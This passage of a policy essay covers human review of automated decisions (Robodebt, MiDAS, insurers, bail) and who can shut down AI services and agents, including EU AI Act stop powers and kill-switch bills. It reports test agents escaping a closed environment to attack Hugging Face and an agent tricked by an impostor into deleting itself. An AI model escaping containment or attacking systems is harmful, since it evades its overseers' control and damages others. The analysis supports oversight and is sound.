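Even reviewers with the time and freedom to help people may not do so. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals received recommendations from either a program designed to be fair or one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair program than the other, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

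### How Robodebt removed the checks

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government used tax records to demand repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. After a change of government, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, investigated it. The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in the overview of its report, which is reproduced in a law blog post, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

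Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid over a whole year. The program divided that amount evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman is out of work from July to December, truthfully reports no income and receives benefits. She then finds a job and earns A$26,000 by the end of June. The program assigns her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, so it counts A$1,000 as undeclared for each fortnight she was unemployed.

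The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared tax and welfare records for years, but its compliance officers had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate.

| Task | Before Robodebt | Online version, from September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Officers review about 20,000 a year, those most likely to involve a large overpayment. | The department sends 20,000 letters a week. |
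| Checking the record | An officer reads the file and contacts the recipient. | The letter tells the recipient to explain the mismatch on a website and gives no phone number for the compliance staff. |
| Finding out actual pay | The officer can require details from the employer. | The recipient has to find payslips that may be five years old. |
| Calculating the debt | Officers seldom average, and usually with the recipient's agreement. | The program averages if the recipient doesn't reply or can't explain the mismatch. |

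The department removed these checks in two main steps. First, in the pilot and manual versions of 2015, staff still handled the cases but could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. Only about 40% of recipients in the pilots made contact. The department then automated the process without properly evaluating either version, although its managers could have predicted that most people would not reply and that the program would average their income.

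The government needed the automation to reach the savings it had promised. The 2015 budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. The department planned to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, officers would have needed about 43 years. They had already reviewed the most promising cases from those years, so the remaining ones were probably worth much less.

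By January 27, 2017, the program had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system. They also faced a 10% penalty, and the notices did not explain how the program had calculated the debt. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission calling the rules "extremely rigid", because the program could not depart from them until a person changed the code.

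The EDPS uses Robodebt as an example of reviewers who could overrule a program but were under pressure to process as many debts as possible. That description fits the manual version better than the online one. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the Commission's report as finding "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people of them during the online phase. Most online decisions therefore had no reviewer, and oversight depended on officials and outside bodies that could act on the scheme as a whole.

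### Five years of warnings

Several people had good evidence against Robodebt before it began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be unlawful. The same year Human Services found that just over 95% of the averaged debts it checked differed from manual calculations, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

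In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed a document that said the proposal would need a change in the law. The version that ministers approved in March did not mention averaging and said that no new law was needed. The people who later gave warnings had different powers, and most could not end the scheme alone.

| Who | What they could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
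| Compliance officers | Warn their managers | In early 2017 an officer, Colleen Taylor, emailed the head of Human Services about the "very dramatic change" in how the department calculated debts. The scheme continued. |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government | Investigate and publish criticism | Officials gave misleading explanations, and his report of April 2017 did not question whether averaging was legal. |
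| Tax office | Object to the use of its data | In July 2017 a director asked Human Services to "cease and desist" unless it explained how it was using the data. |
| Appeals tribunal | Cancel one person's debt | Members repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases and kept averaging. |
| Outside lawyers | Give legal advice | In August 2018 a law firm's draft said that averaging was not permissible. Social Services never had it finalised or acted on it. |

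The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes Taylor's email and the tax office's request. Other frontline staff, still afraid of repercussions, wrote to the Commission anonymously to say that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal (Johnson, 2023).

The tribunal's members had the time, evidence and independence to reach the right answer, but they could change only the case in front of them. Because Human Services did not appeal, the cases never reached a higher level. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them.

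Human Services also had the technical means to stop the system. In January 2017, after newspapers had reported absurd debts and a young man's suicide, it paused the online process to fix technical problems, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The process resumed after the Ombudsman's report, which ministers then cited as proof that the scheme was legal. The 2014 advice had given officials the information they needed to look into the legality of averaging, but they were unwilling to act.

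Two women's cases in the Federal Court finally forced the government to act in 2019. In the first, the department avoided a ruling by recalculating Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero. But government lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. On November 19 the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. It then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, with a declaration that her debt was invalid. Renée Leon, who then ran Human Services, had acted against the scheme before the minister who announced the change. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Shorten quoted the Commission's finding that Leon "was in fact the first to take steps for that purpose".

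The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. It settled a class action in November 2020 for A$112 million in compensation, but 54% of those paid received less than A$300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after lawyers reopened the case with evidence the Commission had uncovered. Robodebt had already cost about A$565 million net before that second settlement, as Murray and colleagues note.

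Few officials suffered serious consequences. A government taskforce found that twelve public servants had breached the code of conduct, SBS reported. One of them was Leon. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled officials who were preparing the proposal for ministers, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer them to prosecutors, because their most important admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

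The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments publish the rules their programs follow and give people a clear way to seek review. It also called for a body with the power to audit automated decisions, and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. The last of these would have made Taylor's email harder to ignore. Terry Carney, a former member of the appeals tribunal and an early critic of averaging, finds in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms give individuals more protection but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

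### Michigan's fraud findings

At about the same time, in October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a similar program called MiDAS, which searched for fraud by comparing records from claimants and employers. It too could spread a person's earnings evenly over weeks in which they had not worked. When the records did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. Claimants then had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times its value, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

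The state later rechecked the findings, so we can compare decisions the program made alone with those in which staff took part. Robert Charette reported the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018).

| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Number | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Cases with staff involvement had about half the error rate of those without, but nearly 10,000 people in them were still falsely accused. The cases were not assigned at random, so staff may have handled those with stronger evidence. Even so, an error rate of 44% is far too high for a working review. Staff would probably have caught many of these mistakes by phoning the claimant or the employer.

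A union and several claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fraud findings without staff involvement that August. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to people it had wrongly accused. Like the Australians, they had to go to court for a remedy. Each had been entitled to appeal much earlier, but many found out about the accusation only when the state began to take their money.

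### Doctors who sign and doctors who read

American health insurers generally need a doctor to reject a claim on medical grounds. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica reported in 2023 how Cigna met this requirement. A program checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna considered suitable for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim did not match, the program passed it to a company doctor, who could reject a whole batch of claims without opening a patient's file.

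Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per file, the same claims would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna replied that the program speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures and that nobody went without care, because the review took place after treatment. But patients whose claims were rejected could still be billed for the treatment.

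UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff could recommend a longer stay, but those who did so often would miss their target. UnitedHealth says the prediction is only a guide and that the company decides on coverage by Medicare's rules.

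Patients and their families sued both companies. In 2025 federal judges in Minnesota and California dismissed some claims. They let others proceed, partly because the insurers' own documents had said that clinicians or doctors would make these decisions. The rulings did not settle whether the accusations were true, but they suggest that a company can break its contract if it promises customers a real decision by a doctor and provides only nominal oversight.

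In January 2026 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began a six-state trial in which companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments. Only a clinician may refuse a request. However, the companies can earn a share of the spending they prevent, so their clinicians may not be fully independent even if they read every file.

### When discretion helped

The best evidence that reviewers can recognise a program's mistakes in real work comes from child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families the county should investigate. Since 2016 a program has shown the workers risk scores from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the program calculate some scores from incorrect data, and the workers didn't know.

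Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this accident in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) to compare the scores workers had seen with scores recalculated from the correct data. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation.

Besides the score, the workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they might notice a score that made little sense. The study shows that they had not simply handed their judgement over to the program. It doesn't show that they could judge risk better than a properly working program, because it defines a wrong score as one that differs from what the program should have calculated.

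Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues followed the same office over four years in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If the county had followed the program alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%, though a smaller gap doesn't prove that more of the decisions were right.

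American judges have often done the opposite. In 2011 Kentucky made release without cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but let judges override it. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate score. Judges also have an incentive to be strict, since the public may blame them if someone they release commits a crime but will rarely hear about a person they detained needlessly.

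Judges vary widely around this average. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of bail decisions by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the program when they overruled it, and most of them did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the program in both accuracy and fairness.

These better judges were apparently more likely to use relevant information that the program didn't have, and less likely to overreact to a striking detail. The Allegheny workers also had independent information, and they made similar decisions every day. Discretion therefore seems to help when reviewers have useful information that the program lacks and are free to act on it. A right to disagree is of little use to reviewers who see only the program's score or a summary of the file, because they would have only a hunch as grounds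 for overruling the program.

### Meaningful review in European and British law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a contract or consent allows the decision, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human reconsider it.

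Institutions can get around the word "solely" by adding a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance that requires meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, not "just a token gesture". In April 2023, a Dutch appeal court applied this test to Uber's closure of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic in most of the cases.

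In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another way to avoid Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. If so, the agency would have no duties under Article 22, although it could explain the score. The bank could point to a person who signed the refusal, even if that person couldn't explain the score. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

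Under this ruling, a program's influence on a decision matters more than who signs it. National courts must still decide how strong that influence has to be, which is difficult when a bank considers a score along with other facts. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as automated whenever reviewers rely heavily on its advice, which would be a sensible precaution for an insurer whose doctors spend 1.2 seconds on a claim.

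Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since the main changes took effect in February 2026, organisations can make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the people affected and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", so a token reviewer no longer exempts a decision from the rules.

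The British definition is clearer, but the protection mostly comes after the decision. Robodebt's victims could also seek a review, but many didn't understand the notice or never received it. The EU's AI Act has separate oversight duties for high-risk systems, which apply before anyone complains.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks laws like these ask people to do something they generally can't. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stressed the reviewer's discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

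He argues that all three approaches fail. An institution can satisfy the first by having someone approve decisions without checking them. The second relies on people to recognize when a program is wrong, which most studies find they do badly, in line with the experiments on automation bias. The third doesn't define "meaningful", and the measures its supporters suggest, such as explanations, often make people trust a wrong answer more.

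Green's second argument is that a government's promise of human review makes officials and the public feel safe enough to accept a program they would otherwise reject. If the program then harms someone, its makers and the managers who bought it can blame the employee who failed to catch the error. For example, after Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the investigators had not chosen to buy it.

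Green finds a contradiction in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same sentence without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it must be good enough to justify the changes.

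His alternative moves the main check to the time before an agency adopts a program. It has two stages:

1. The agency explains in writing why the program suits the decision, and shows with experiments that staff can oversee it and that their decisions improve.
2. The public or an elected body reviews this evidence and can refuse permission.

A program should have a smaller role the less reliable it is and the more the decision depends on individual circumstances. Green would ban some uses. For simple decisions and a well-tested program, he would allow automation with little or no human review, because unnecessary overrides can make the results worse. He would also require agencies to keep monitoring how staff use a program after adopting it.

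The studies of Allegheny and of the best judges are the most direct evidence against Green's claim that people can't correct programs. Green cites the Allegheny study but gives more weight to the larger body of evidence that supports his claim. The two positions are compatible if an agency has to test its own reviewers, because Allegheny's workers might pass a test that most bail judges would fail.

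Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price reply differently in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), pointing out that people in automated systems do more than correct errors. An official can also give reasons, take responsibility or treat someone with dignity, and they want lawmakers to specify which of these roles the official should have. A woman wrongly told she owes money may value a person who listens to her, even if that person is no more accurate than the program. This is a reason to provide someone to talk to, but it doesn't make an unreliable program acceptable.

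Robodebt reveals a weakness in Green's proposal. Ministers approved the scheme in advance and the Ombudsman examined it afterwards, but both relied on information from officials who wanted it to continue. Publication would have helped, because outsiders could have seen the averaging rule and asked whether anyone had tested it. But an agency that hides such a rule from ministers might also leave it out of a public report.

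Johann Laux tries to allow for this by designing oversight on the assumption that anyone involved may be mistaken or biased. The EDPS recommends his approach, which it calls "institutionalised distrust". Like Green, Laux wants agencies to justify and test what they use. He would also rotate the overseers, give the decision to several people, limit each body's power and let those affected go to court. Court action did the most to end Robodebt, because the department could ignore a tribunal that cancelled one debt at a time but could not risk a Federal Court judgment on the method behind all the debts.

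## Who may stop an AI service or an AI agent

Cancelling one Robodebt notice did not stop the program that calculated the others. An AI agent can be harder to stop than that program because its parts often run on computers that belong to different companies. A model produces text, such as a request to pay a claim, and a separate program carries out the request using accounts and passwords that someone has given it. The program may keep working through the requests it already holds after the model stops, and stopping the program leaves the model available to everyone else who uses it.

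### Who can cut what

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and three colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, describes the levels at which someone could shut off an AI system, from chips and other physical equipment to software and network connections. Each level has an "intervention owner", who controls the switch there and may not be the company that developed the AI. An owner can act narrowly or broadly, for instance by disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre.

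Suppose the travel insurer now lets an agent settle and pay claims. The insurer rents the model from a developer and runs the agent's program on a cloud provider's servers. The table combines CSET's levels with a similar list by Perez.

| Who | What they can cut | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The claims handler who uses the agent | Her own session | Other handlers' sessions |
| The insurer | The agent's access to the bank account, or the whole program | Payments the bank is already processing |
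| The model's developer | The insurer's access to the model, or everyone's | The program, with the requests it already holds |
| The cloud provider | The server that runs the program | The model, and any copy of the program on another server |
| A network operator | Traffic to and from one address, or many | Work that needs no connection, and traffic that takes another route |
| A data centre or power company | One chip, or a whole building | Copies of the model in other data centres |
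| A regulator or court | Nothing directly, though it may be able to order the others to act | Everything, until they obey |

If the agent starts paying false claims, the insurer should first cut off the agent's access to the bank account. The model may keep approving claims, but no more money leaves the account. If the insurer calls the developer first and the developer cuts off the model, the program can still send payments the model has already requested. The best place to interrupt the agent is often the one closest to the harm, but the insurer has to know where the harm is occurring.

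When a criminal misuses a commercial model, the response is fairly simple because the model's developer can restrict access. If an agent has escaped from a closed environment without its operator's knowledge, several owners may have to act together and accept more disruption. Feldgoise and colleagues write that before anyone orders a shutdown, officials need to know where the incident comes from, what to shut off to end it with the least disruption, who controls it, how to reach them, and how to check that the shutdown worked.

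Owners may cooperate voluntarily, but this isn't guaranteed. From 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain Conficker, a worm that spread between computers. Perez quotes a participant who said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

### How the EU's AI Act divides the power

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on stopping AI systems. Most concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

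| Article | Who acts | What they can or must do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The person assigned to oversee the system | Can halt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, which the provider must build in |
| 26(5) | The deployer | Must suspend its own use if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk |
| 79 | A national market surveillance authority | Must make the operator correct, withdraw or recall a risky system that breaks the rules, within 15 working days at most, and must step in if the operator fails to |
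| 80 | The same authority | Can act against a system that its provider wrongly classed as not high-risk |
| 81 | The European Commission and member states | If the Commission finds a national measure justified, every member state must restrict the system |
| 82 | The national authority | Must require action on a high-risk system that follows the rules but is still dangerous |
| 83 | The national authority | Must restrict or recall a system with lasting formal faults, such as missing documentation |
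| 93 | The Commission | Can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it |

A provider that ignores a measure under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties on high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as hiring or credit, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products such as lifts. The powers of the national authorities and the Commission have applied since August 2, 2026. For at least sixteen months, an authority can therefore order a dangerous system off the market even though the law does not yet require the system to have a stop button.

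No public authority may press that button, even when it exists. An authority can stop a running system only by ordering a recall, which the Act defines broadly enough to include disabling the system. The limit of fifteen working days is reasonable for a faulty product on sale, but far too long for an agent that is emptying bank accounts. Providers also have between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. The Act sets out who must inform whom but, as Perez points out, doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

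The duty to act can also fall to a company less able to act. A business that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system becomes the provider, although the original firm may still run the model. The original firm must give the new provider technical access, but mainly to help it show the system meets the rules.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez looked for stopping rules in forty laws, standards, policies and other instruments on AI and found binding ones in seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU's Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system while it is running.

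In Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. No single agency is responsible, so Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency. Vietnam's law divides the responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension or recall. California's act is much narrower. If a customer modifies a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

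The figure of seven in forty somewhat exaggerates the shortage. Perez counted thirteen similar state laws on companion chatbots separately, and counting them as one would make the figure seven in 28. Nine of the forty are technical standards or company commitments, which don't have the force of law. The survey also leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving. Texas, for example, can suspend a company's authorisation to operate an unsafe driverless vehicle.

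No rule in force provides for stopping an AI agent at the servers that run its program, at the chips or at the power supply. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit in their safety policies to delaying or withholding a model in some circumstances, but none of these policies provides for halting a model that is already running.

### What stopped harmful systems in practice

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified each incident independently. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

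| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and a built-in cutoff accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. Other stops came from agency orders, such as the grounding of the 737 MAX, and court orders, such as the Federal Court's decision on a Robodebt debt.

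The share of dangerous systems that run on unchecked may be lower than four in five, because the database collects things that went wrong and may miss cases where a switch prevented harm. Perez also did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. This crash counts as "no stop", though nobody outside the car could have intervened in time.

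The models also classified each incident without a stop by whether one had been possible. In 340 of the 972, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez found that legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. In many of the 506, the company running the system could have switched it off, but nobody had the legal authority to make it do so.

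The finding about authority is much weaker than the one about how rarely systems are stopped. The two models agreed 91% of the time on whether to include an incident and 80% of the time on what stopped the system, but only 60% of the time on whether a stop had been possible. After correcting for chance, agreement on that last question was low (a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Perez also rechecked 24 cases, mostly hard ones, on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

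One of his classification rules also favours the legal explanation. Whenever the harm came from AI-generated content spread through online platforms, such as a deepfake, the models had to record the missing element as legal. Perez reasoned that victims mainly lack a law to force platforms in other countries to remove the content. But he accepted that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance, which is a technical problem.

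He had used the rule to settle disagreements in 78 cases, and found that counting those as technical would lower the legal share from 80% to 68%. However, the rule appears in both models' reasoning for 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting all of those as technical would lower the legal share to 41%, and excluding them would lower it to 67%. Authority is often missing, but the 80% figure depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes.

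The pattern is reversed for systems that act on their own. In 35 incidents with agents, nobody had a stop available, although one could have existed. Technology was the missing element in 30 of these and legal authority in five. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. This fits the idea that we need better technical means of stopping agents, but six cases are too few to say much about the software agents that companies now use.

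### The June directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released its most capable model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. The public version, Claude Fable 5, passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

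The government had claimed the authority to stop only some users, but neither it nor Anthropic could carry out that order as written. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. CSET's distinction between narrow and broad cuts mattered here because a company that could sort its users would have caused much less disruption.

The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. The government pointed to a way to bypass the safeguards but published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do similar things. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

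Access returned in stages, and Fable came back worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass. As with the 737 MAX, the authorities worked out the conditions for return only after the withdrawal. The legal basis was an export rule, which was written to control what leaves the country and would be a poor tool against a model that was dangerous to Americans at home.

### The July intrusion

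In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when about 1,200 agents broke out of the closed test environment. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

OpenAI had full authority over its agents and controlled the machines they ran on, but it lacked information, the first of the five conditions of capacity. It did not know there was anything to stop, so a better stop button would not have helped. Hugging Face had the information but controlled only its own systems. It could shut the agents out of those, but it could not switch them off at their source or protect another company they might have tried next.

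The attack ended because its target had a capable security team with its own AI agents. A small hospital or a town's waterworks might not have noticed the attack. For incidents like this one, a duty to monitor test agents and warn others quickly would probably help more than a government power to order a shutdown, because the government would not have known whom to order.

### A vendor's control as a security risk

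In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government treated a developer's power over its own model as the danger. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

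A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25, 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case.

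The government's worry is broadly understandable, because a commander who relies on a model during an operation can't accept that a private company might change it or switch it off partway through. But a developer that can't access its model also can't stop it when it malfunctions. If the military runs a model that the developer can't access, it needs its own way to shut the model down and staff who can tell when to do so.

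Several bills would require developers to keep the kind of control that the Pentagon objected to. The two positions are compatible if the law separates the ability to stop a system from the authority to decide when to stop it. A developer could maintain the switch but be forbidden to use it on certain customers without an order from a named authority, though those customers would still have to trust the developer to obey.

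### Bills in America and a refusal in Britain

California's legislature passed the first major proposal, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down training, the model and every version under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers above a certain size to be able to stop a model from answering, end a user's access, block a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Perez calls the bill the first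 American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. The bill was still in committee in September.

Newsom returned to the idea on September 18 with an executive order on independent oversight and an AI kill switch. The recommendations that followed in November would let California order an immediate shutdown of dangerous models in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. In the same week, three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority to stop models posing a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that summaries of the two plans do not specify what evidence would establish an emergency or such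 a danger.

In Britain, by contrast, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, but the government refused within days. Kelly (2026) reported the call in September in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

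The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a similar argument in December. He told the BBC that no one country could pass an AI law, and that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

The government is right that Britain cannot stop an attack launched from foreign servers by switching off its own, but many incidents are local. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a global shutdown would be "an almost impossible thing to do", whereas a local one can be as simple as unplugging a cable. He thought local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far. If an agent at a British water company started to misuse the pumps, an order to the company or its cloud provider would work wherever the model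 had been developed. The government's objection is therefore stronger against a national off-switch than against narrower emergency powers.

### Why a company might not use its own switch

A company may be able to stop its system and still choose not to, so supporters of a public power to stop systems do not have to show that companies lack the ability. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one would be trivial to build, because a shutdown costs the company money and helps its competitors. The 340 incidents in which a stop was available and nobody used it fit this explanation, though some of those companies may not have known about the harm in time.

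A public authority may be more willing than a developer to order a shutdown, because it does not lose customers by doing so. But it knows less about the system. Even an experienced regulator can wait too long for data, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. A new AI authority would need its own experts and direct access to evidence. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the developer to judge whether the model was dangerous.

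Frazier and Klaassen (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which half of American adults said that AI development should pause. Support for a pause does not settle who should hold a kill switch, and they warn that kill-switch proposals leave unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

### Misuse

Someone could use a kill switch to punish a company, silence a service or attack a rival. This worry is plausible because the California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic using a security power it already had. A shutdown power would give officials a faster way to do the same.

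Switches built into AI chips could let one country shut down computers in another. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) objected to proposals for controls on exported AI chips, arguing that they would raise costs and make foreign customers fear that Washington could shut down their computers. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working if none arrived. Silence would then stop a system instead of letting it continue, as it does when a computer needs human approval to act in Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This would stop systems that nobody could otherwise reach, but anyone who blocked the messages could also shut down every data centre that depended on them.

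A more immediate danger is that an impostor gives the stop order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because it mistook a stranger who had copied its owner's display name for the owner. A separate system, not the agent, should therefore check who sent a stop order and whether that person may give it. If the order is valid, that system should stop the agent without the agent's help.

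### Collateral damage

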